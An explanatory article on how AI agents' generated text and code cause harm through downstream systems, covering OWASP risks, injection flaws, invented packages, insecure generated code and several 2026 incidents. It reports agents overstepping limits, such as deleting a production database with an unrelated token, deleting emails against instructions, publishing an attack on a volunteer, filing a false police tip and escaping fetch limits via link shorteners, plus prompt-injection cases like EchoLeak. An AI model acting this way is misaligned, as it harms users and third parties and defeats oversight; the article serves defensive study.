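# Unsafe AI outputs in automated systems: how generated text and code cause harm, and how guardrails and toxicity filters are tested

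## How a model's text becomes an action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, a person reads the output. Developers also connect models to other software, where the text may become a database query, an email, a terminal command or a change to somebody's files. A *downstream system* is a program that receives a model's output and does something with it. A *harmful completion* is text or code that would cause harm if someone read it, published it or acted on it. The harm may lie in the words themselves, as with abuse or instructions for making a weapon, or it may come from a program carrying out text that looks harmless.

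Developers try to prevent both kinds of harm with *guardrails*, which are checks outside the model that can block, change or flag its inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails come from content moderation, such as toxicity classifiers, which are models that score how likely people are to see a text as rude, abusive or hateful. Others come from software security, where the long-standing advice is to distrust outside input and give a program only the access it needs.

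### From a request to a deleted branch

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding tool, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from that log, in which a user asked for old branches to be removed. A branch is a separate line of work in Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a server that colleagues share, or on both. The model listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

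The model itself deleted nothing. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. For the branch request, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the programmer's message, together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a specification of the arguments it accepts. One of the tools runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.
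2. The model produces a *tool call*: the name of the shell tool and, as its argument, a command that lists branches.
3. The application extracts the command and runs it.
4. The application adds the result, a list of branch names, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model produces a second tool call, this time with a delete command. The application runs that too and returns the result.
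6. The model writes a closing message to the programmer, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

A language model that runs in such a loop, making tool calls and choosing the next step from the results, is an *agent*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour for OpenAI's models, in which the model suggests an action and the developer's code carries it out. The action therefore always exists first as text, and a check can stop it before it runs. Who can make that check depends on the tool. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the developer's application usually receives the call and its result together, so a check in the developer's own code comes too late to stop the action.

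Developers can put checks at five points on this path, and the branch request gets past some of them easily.

A check on the *input* examines the user's message and every file, web page and command result that the loop feeds back to the model. Claude Code, for instance, scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, and adds a warning before the model receives them. An input check would find nothing here, because the request and the list of branch names are both harmless.

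A check on the output text scores the model's words. A toxicity classifier would pass the delete command because it contains no toxic language.

An *action gate* checks a proposed tool call before it takes effect. In Claude Code's auto mode, the gate is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and allows or blocks each call. Anthropic says this gate would block the delete because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. The gate needs both the request and the command to catch this, because neither is alarming alone.

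The *permissions of the downstream system* are a different kind of check because they don't depend on judging what anyone meant. If the agent's login on the shared server can read branches but not delete them, the server rejects a delete command regardless of why the model wrote it.

The last check is *human approval*, in which the application shows the command to the programmer and waits. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use the automated gate instead. A programmer who reads the approval prompt can supply the one fact that every other check lacks, namely which branches the request was about.

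### A reply that nobody reads first

If the programmer had put the same request to a chatbot with no tools, it might have suggested the same bad command. But the programmer would have had to copy the command, paste it into a terminal and press enter, and at any of these steps might have noticed that it pointed at the shared server. The person reading a chatbot's output acts as a check that nobody had to design. A pipeline that executes the output directly has no such reader, so bad output takes effect unless the developer adds another check.

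Text can cause harm just by being read, as when someone believes a false answer or receives an abusive message, but the range of possible harm is much wider when a model's output also triggers actions. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told the software security firm ReversingLabs that a manipulated chatbot can embarrass its owner, while a manipulated agent can do real harm. In the same article, Jeremy London of Keeper Security said that most AI applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when security practitioners first ranked their risks, and that by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permissions had become the norm.

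### Improper output handling and excessive agency

The ranking London had in mind comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious risks in software. Its GenAI Security Project maintains a Top 10 for applications built on large language models, and two of the entries concern how a model's text becomes an action.

*Improper output handling* is a failure to check, clean or encode a model's output before passing it to another component. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose input should be validated. Without validation, generated text can introduce familiar software flaws into a browser, a database or a shell.

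*Excessive agency* concerns what the system is able to do at all. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* it is the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to three roots, and its own example, an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email, has all three:

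- *Excessive functionality.* The assistant only has to read mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send it.
- *Excessive permissions.* The assistant logs in to the mail service with more than read-only access.
- *Excessive autonomy.* The assistant can send a message without the user reviewing it and pressing "send".

In OWASP's scenario, an attacker sends an email with instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Removing any one of the three excesses would stop the attack, even if the model followed the instructions.

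One incident can involve both weaknesses. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns requests into database queries. A user asks it to delete every table, and the application runs the query without checking it, which is improper output handling. The application's account also has permission to delete tables, which a feature for asking questions is unlikely to need. In the branch deletion, by contrast, the command was well formed and did what it appeared to do, so validating its syntax would not have prevented it. The problem was that an agent could delete shared work based on a vague sentence.

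In the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), published in August, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. In the project's announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says the new edition reflects AI's move from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. He says security has to put enforceable controls around what those agents can access and do.

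Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases for the 2026 edition, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. It gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one quarter. Excessive agency ranked high in both.

Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that output handling dropped to tenth place because everything above it became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". The entry's scope grew, and it now includes programs that automatically fetch any link a model writes. Prompt injection, the top entry, would not have made the list on raw incidents alone. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*,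 OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but it also means that the order reflects expert opinion more than measured frequency.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting that agency leaves an organisation less secure. He may be right about some systems. But *excessive* agency means more than the task needs, so an agent assigned to make repairs would keep the access required to make them. His objection applies to cutting access indiscriminately, which OWASP does not recommend.

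### Five causes of a dangerous action

OWASP's definition applies regardless of why a model's output is bad. Anyone choosing guardrails has to consider the cause, though, because it determines whether there is anything suspicious to detect before the action itself. The same delete command could have five causes.

An agent can cause harm because its user wants it to, as when a departing employee tells it to delete the team's branches and it complies. Anthropic lists only the other four causes, in which the agent does something other than what its user wanted. The company does make this distinction when it studies real use. In a review of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, a model graded each session on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

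The agent may make an honest mistake, such as taking shared branches for the programmer's own. Anthropic describes this as misunderstanding the "blast radius", the range of things that an action affects. Such mistakes are easy to make because a model receives a tool's description and results but never the code behind it. *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, from SC Media UK, reports a larger case involving junctions, which are links from one folder to another.

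An *overeager action* is one an agent takes to further the user's goal without the user's authorisation. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error halfway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. In practice, overeagerness is hard to distinguish from error. Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, but also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds like a mistake.

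In *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in content that the model reads, such as a file in the repository, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. (OWASP uses the term more broadly, to include users' own messages that alter a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.) Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains in the ReversingLabs article that this works because instructions and data reach the model through a single channel, and no reliable method exists to keep them apart. Every defence so far makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out.

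Finally, the model may pursue a goal of its own. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release. NIST, the US standards institute, includes the possibility in a request for information on agent security, alongside models that meet the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose. The version of that request in the Federal Register (2026) adds models with deliberately placed backdoors. A backdoored model serves whoever tampered with it, so it does not fit neatly under either of the last two causes.

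The cause of a harmful action often makes little difference to an action gate. Anthropic's answer to all four causes on its list is to block the action. The cause matters a great deal earlier on the path, where a filter checks the model's input. A harmful request or a planted instruction leaves something in the input for the filter to catch, but a mistake or an overeager action may not, because everything the model read was harmless and the reasoning that led to the deletion looked like ordinary problem-solving. A user who asks for harm has already consented to it, so a gate that checks for consent also needs some rules that no user can waive.

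### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Any check that sorts harmful from harmless will sometimes err, and its errors come in two kinds. The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that the check lets through. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose that a gate reviews 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of them harmful:

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
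|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false-negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the false-positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Each rate uses its own row's total as the denominator. A single accuracy figure combines the two rows, so it can mislead. This gate is right in 97.1% of cases but still lets through a fifth of the harmful actions, and a gate that allowed everything would be right in 95% of cases. Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, nearly a third of the 59 blocks are mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

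Making the gate stricter moves actions from the "allows" column to the "blocks" column in both rows, so misses fall and wrongful blocks rise. A gate that blocks everything misses nothing, but it is useless. How strict the gate should be depends on how much harm each error does. A team may lose its work because of a miss, while a wrongful block may mean the agent has to try again.

Both rates also require someone to have labelled every action harmful or harmless. An email that forwards passwords to a stranger is easy to label, but the label for deleting a dozen remote branches depends on what the programmer meant by "my old branches", and two careful people reading the same session could well disagree.

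## Generated text that another program runs

Like permissions, keeping data separate from commands protects a system without requiring a judgment about what anyone meant. If a database receives a customer's name only as a value, and never as part of a command, the protection works whatever the name contains and whoever wrote it. This kind of protection belongs at the point where a program interprets the text, so the first job for anyone who builds or reviews such a system is to list every program that interprets it.

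Generated text often reaches more programs than it first appears to. A support tool's reply may go to a browser, a mail program and a log viewer, and each gives certain characters a special meaning. To find all these programs, a developer has to follow the output from the model to every place where software parses it, including after it has been stored. Most cases involve one of four kinds of interpreter: a code interpreter or shell, a database, a web page or a package installer.

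### A code interpreter or shell

A code interpreter runs whatever program it receives, with the permissions of the account it runs under. A shell does the same with commands, and some characters start another command or redirect output. If generated text reaches either one unchecked, anyone who can influence the text can run code on the machine. Security engineers call this *code injection* when the text reaches a code interpreter and *command injection* when it reaches a shell.

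An early case involved LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component passed model output to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as a program, so an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run arbitrary code. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected, and ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) links to the patch. The patch left the same kind of flaw elsewhere in the library. That August, GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) described another way to run arbitrary code, through two other functions, in versions before 0.0.236.

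The best fix is often a more limited interpreter. A calculator, for example, can use a parser that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs instead of running Python, and that parser can't open a file, whatever the model writes. Products that must run generated programs need an isolated, disposable environment with no passwords in it, no network connection unless the task requires one, and limits on time and memory.

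Another, simpler fix is for the application to run system commands without a shell. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked six coding agents to rebuild a service that attaches storage to a server by running a system command. Four agents passed the parts of the command as a list, so no shell interpreted the stored values. The other two joined the parts into one string and handed it to a shell. All six versions passed the functional tests, but only the four that used a list withstood an injected command.

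### A database

A database parses a query, usually written in SQL, and returns or changes rows. *SQL injection* happens when text meant as a value becomes part of the command. The standard fix is a *prepared statement*. The application sends the query with placeholders where the values belong, and the database parses it in that form. The application sends the values separately, so the database treats any quotation marks or SQL keywords in them as ordinary text.

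Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* applies the same idea to language models. The model returns a structured choice, such as "look up products" with a category, and the application inserts that category into a query written by a developer. This suits a tool that answers a limited range of questions, but it can't protect one in which the model writes the whole query, because that query has no fixed part to keep separate from the values.

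For free-form queries, more of the protection has to come from the database account's permissions. In OWASP's example, a read-only account would have stopped the request to delete every table.

Vanna, a library that answers questions by querying a database, shows why the list of interpreters that run generated text has to be complete. According to a report on Vulners, Vanna's "ask" function turned a question into SQL, ran it, and charted the results by running Python code that the model wrote. *CVE-2024-5565*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that prompt injection could replace the chart code with arbitrary Python. Applications were exposed if they passed outside input to the function with charts switched on, which was the default.

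A read-only database account would not have helped, since the harmful text went to Python. Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, which covers a second report about the same function, identifies the root cause as the lack of a sandbox for generated code. The fix is therefore to run the chart code in isolation, or to switch charts off wherever outsiders can ask questions. An application could also avoid generated code by letting the model choose a chart type and columns, then drawing the chart itself.

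### A correct query with the wrong rows

A query can be valid, harmless in form and still leak data. Suppose that an online shop gives its customers a support chat that turns questions into database queries. The shop's table of orders looks like this:

| Order | Customer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | Ana | late |
| 502 | Ben | late |
| 503 | Ana | delivered |
| 504 | Chloe | late |

Ana signs in and asks which orders are late. The model writes:

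`SELECT order_id, customer, status FROM orders WHERE status = 'late';`

The query matches Ana's literal request. It returns orders 501, 502 and 504, two of which belong to other people. A filter for dangerous commands would not block the query, because it contains none. A read-only account doesn't help either, because the harm comes from reading the data. The developer could instruct the model to add a condition on the customer to every query, but then each customer's privacy depends on the model never omitting that condition, whether by mistake or because a user's prompt led it to.

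A database setting called *row-level security* prevents the leak. A database administrator gives the table a rule that lets the chat's account read only the signed-in customer's rows. The database applies this rule to every query, so the same SQL now returns only order 501.

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, administrator accounts bypass such rules, and the account that owns the table does too by default. The chat therefore needs its own ordinary account. The customer's identity must also come from something a generated query can't change, such as a separate database login for each customer. If the tool has to answer only a few kinds of question, pre-written queries are simpler. The application then takes the customer number from the signed-in session instead of from the model.

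### A web page

HTML contains both text to display and instructions for the browser, such as to run a script or load an image from another server. In *cross-site scripting*, an outsider's text runs as a script in someone else's browser, where it may be able to read that person's session or act in their name. A model can pass such text along when it summarises a hostile web page.

The basic fix is *escaping*, which converts special characters so that the browser displays them instead of interpreting them as markup. A developer can often get the same protection by inserting the reply as plain text. Auth0's example does this by replacing the browser property `innerHTML` with `textContent`, which treats any markup in the reply as ordinary text.

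Many chat products show formatted replies with links and images, however, so they can't treat everything as plain text. Images are a particular risk because a browser fetches them without a click, and the address it requests can send information to an outside server.

In 2025, Microsoft fixed a related flaw, known as EchoLeak, in 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and files. Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes the flaw. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a routine question, the assistant retrieved the email, followed the instructions and gathered internal data. The data then left through a link in the reply, without the employee having to open the email or click on anything.

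GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw under Microsoft's title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and tags the product as an exclusively hosted service, meaning the software runs on Microsoft's servers, not customers' own. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May 2025, a month before the public record appeared.

The suitable fix for this kind of leak is to block remote content, so that displaying a reply never causes a request to a server outside the operator's control. Escaping scripts would not stop the leak, because a link is a legitimate part of a formatted reply. Developers can remove external images before the reply reaches the browser and show the full address of any link. A *content security policy*, a list of servers the browser may load material from, adds a second barrier. It shouldn't be the only one,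 because Positive Technologies includes a bypass of such a policy among the techniques behind EchoLeak.

### A package installer

Programmers usually install some of the code they need as *packages*, bundles that others have published to public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Given a package's name, an installer downloads the package and anything else it requires, and may run some of the code immediately. Almost anyone can publish a package under a name that nobody has taken.

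Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for someone to install it, a technique called *slopsquatting*. A syntax check can't catch the problem because the generated command is valid, and once the attacker has registered the name, the command installs the attacker's package.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the researcher Eriksen describes registering the package name react-codeshift on January 14, 2026, before any attacker did. A language model had made up the name, and 237 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. The name had spread through files of agent instructions, which people copied and even translated without checking. Eriksen's package was empty, but Aikido, the security company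 that published his account, reports that agents following those instructions kept downloading it a couple of times a day.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names when writing code. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. Recurring names are the most useful to an attacker, who can discover them in advance.

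Newer models do better than that overall average. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in 199,840 responses against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model among the five, was in the same range as the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov counted install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed.

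Invented packages are hard to count accurately. Churilov lowered his earlier figures by about a fifth, mostly because he had counted correct import statements as invented packages when the module name differed from the package name. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier methods could also mistake modules that come with a programming language for invented packages, which inflated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. A developer comparing models on this measure should check how each study handled both problems.

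All these rates come from ordinary programming requests. Models do much worse when the request itself contains a false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request to use an npm package that did not exist. One supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. In a separate test, the model that invented packages least often in the study described a fictitious package for cleaning untrusted HTML and attributed it to Microsoft. A developer who believed that answer could have installed a stranger's code to filter hostile input.

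Attackers don't yet seem to exploit most of these names. Churilov found that within roughly six months, people had published real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. Churilov counted 104 names that all five models invented, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

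Checking that a package exists is not enough because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, an attacker may already have registered the name. Aikido advises verifying the publisher as well as the name. For packages that a team has already approved, *pinning* helps. A file records each package's exact version and a checksum, a short code computed from the package's contents, and the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. Pinning can't establish that a new package deserved approval in the first place. An agent should install only from the pinned list or from a private registry of approved packages. A request for any other package should wait until someone has checked who publishes it and whether the project it claims to belong to mentions it.

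### Why one sanitising step cannot cover all four

Cleaning a model's output once, when it arrives, does not make it safe for every component that later receives it, because the elements that need neutralising depend on the component. Vulnerability registers place very different flaws in one class, but this does not mean that a single cleaning step would prevent them all. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) assigns the LangChain flaw to a class in which software fails to neutralise special elements before sending text to a downstream component, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives EchoLeak the same class.

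Cleaning text for one interpreter can make it unsafe for another. The character `<` opens a tag in HTML, means "less than" in SQL, and makes a shell command read its input from a file. Deleting it everywhere would break a query for products with a price below 50 and garble a reply about temperatures below 5°C. Escaping it for HTML turns it into `&lt;`, which is right for a browser but wrong for a database. In a shell, the escaped version is worse than the original because `&` and `;` both end a command.

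Character filters would also miss two of the cases above. Ana's query contained no suspicious characters, and the danger came from which rows the account could read. An invented package name looks just like a real one, so the danger depends on who owns the name.

Auth0 recommends encoding output for the specific place where an application will use it, rather than only stripping out bad characters. This means storing the original text and converting it just before it reaches each interpreter. For example, an application might save a reply to a database through a prepared statement, then escape it for HTML when displaying it on a page. It is still useful to check at the start that the output has the expected shape, such as a number where the application needs one, but this check only makes the later steps easier and can't replace them.

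### Code that works but is not secure

In the cases so far, an interpreter runs the generated text immediately. Coding agents also write software that people keep, and that software will handle input from strangers for years. Its safety depends on whether the model included prepared statements, escaping and access rules.

Wu and colleagues used 150 real vulnerabilities to test whether coding agents write secure code. They removed the affected code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project, which gave 450 tasks. The agents received a description of what the software should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests then checked whether the agents' code worked and, separately, whether a known attack succeeded against it. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and resisted the attack. Between 72% and 82% of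 the working solutions were insecure. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), found that 79.3% of working solutions were insecure for the agent that solved the most tasks.

The results for individual weaknesses line up with several of the interpreters above. The table pools all six agents:

| Weakness in the code | Vulnerabilities tested | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|
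| Command injection through the operating system's shell | 12 | 37.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 6 | 34.7% |
| SQL injection | 8 | 23.7% |
| Access to others' records through an identifier the user supplies | 7 | 20.2% |
| Code injection | 9 | 5.6% |

Each row is based on only a few vulnerabilities, so the exact order means little. Across the whole benchmark, though, Wu and colleagues find that agents more often include protections that are part of writing code well, such as checking the bounds of a list, than rules that nobody stated, such as who may see which data. The query that showed Ana other people's orders was missing one of these unstated rules.

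Every task behind these percentages comes from a place where real programmers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases for most of the set, so the percentages don't describe generated code in general. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used smaller tasks, also chosen for their security relevance, in which a model completes a single function. They collected 380,800 programs from 32 models. For the newest flagship model of each company, between 13% and 28% of all attempts worked but failed the security test, compared with 56% to 75% in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. This gap is a good reason to describe the tasks when quoting either range.

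In every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed, newer models produced more secure code than the earliest ones, but an upgrade can bring back an old weakness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that passes outside input to an interpreter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again. The researchers advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

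Asking for secure code helps too. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 16 to 17 points for two other models. A fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained only about one point. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out, but even in the best result, more than half of the solutions didn't work or weren't secure.

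Developers also cannot rely on the tests that an agent writes for itself. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a tool for importing configuration files and wrote 33 checks of its own. These caught a problem with corrupt files, but none of them tried a malicious file. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests.

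## Agents that send, delete and publish on someone's behalf

Prepared statements, escaping and pinned packages don't stop valid commands that the user never authorised. In 2026, agents deleted a company's database and a researcher's email, published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and sent a false tip to the police.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one with customers' records in it. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. By Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

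1. The agent was working on a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for trying out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into mismatched credentials and chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do this, and found an API token (in effect, a password for programs) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
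4. It sent Railway a delete request with that token, and Railway's API, the interface that programs use, accepted it without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume turned out to hold production data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The rest of the data was recovered two days after the deletion (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The delete request had made the backups look unavailable.

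Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment within a project, but admits that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to certain places but not to certain operations. A token for only the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete its storage.

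Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, which would have made the deletion harmless, but the agent used the API, which erased volumes immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the API. Such a delay has to cover every route to the data, including those that only programs use.

The agent also had written rules. One prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, which, read literally, doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Still, the agent could plausibly have made that guess, since its task was in staging. If it did, the incident combined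 an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect with an overeager search for credentials, much like the one in Anthropic's internal log.

### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at her home, to her main email account. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main account the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

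Yue blames *context compaction*, according to *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* (Particle.news). A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she thinks the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her test inbox could not have revealed the problem if it was too small to fill the model's context.

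Yue noticed and tried to intervene from her phone. The programmer Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which the agent runs one command after another while she asks what it is doing. In a note in one command, the agent proposes to trash everything older than February 15 that isn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue's messages to the agent had no effect, so she had to run to the computer and kill the processes.

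SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, but it is no better as evidence than the PocketOS confession, because her question had put the instruction back into the model's context.

The agent only needed to read the mail to make the suggestions it was asked for. With read-only access, it could not have deleted anything, whatever the summary left out. If the agent is to delete messages later, the application can enforce the wait in its own code, where compaction can't remove it. A stop button should also work through code, by halting the program that runs the loop instead of adding another message for the model to read. Yue's emails were probably recoverable, since Gmail normally keeps trashed messages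 for 30 days.

### An attack on a volunteer

In the same month, another OpenClaw agent harmed someone who had never chosen to use it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, had written up a small performance improvement as an exercise for new programmers. According to Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted AI-generated code for the exercise, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice.

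Shambaugh had followed the project's policy, which requires a human to be involved in every code contribution. The agent had a GitHub account and a blog, and could apparently publish on both without anyone's approval.

It is less clear what the agent's user had asked for. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers two explanations. A person may have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its "soul" file, where OpenClaw keeps a description of the agent's personality. Or the agent may have produced the attack without being told to. The default file includes the instructions to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking", and the agent can rewrite the file itself.

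Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the user asked for the attack or the agent produced it unprompted, because the agent published it either way. That is fair from the point of view of the person attacked, but the difference matters for choosing a safeguard. Asking the user to approve each post could have prevented an attack the agent produced unprompted. A user who wanted the attack would have approved it, so the check would have to come from someone else, such as the company that supplies the model or hosts the blog.

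Railway was able to undo the damage at PocketOS, but nobody could undo the effects of the agent's post. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

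### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model filled in a form on a public website that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It had no relevant information, but it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model was running an automated test in which it interacted with randomly selected websites, including this one.

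The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and shut down the test. It told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its own safeguards did not make the matter less serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that one of these was a federal government form that Anthropic's agents had explicit instructions not to submit. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that protected data, or used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web-fetching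 tool. Anthropic says all the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

An instruction to interact with websites does not distinguish between clicking through a menu and making a statement to the police. Anthropic could have prevented anything from reaching real organisations by running the test on copies of websites or on a network that blocked form submissions. The link-shortening cases are a reason to put such limits in the network and not only in the tool the model uses. Anthropic has turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

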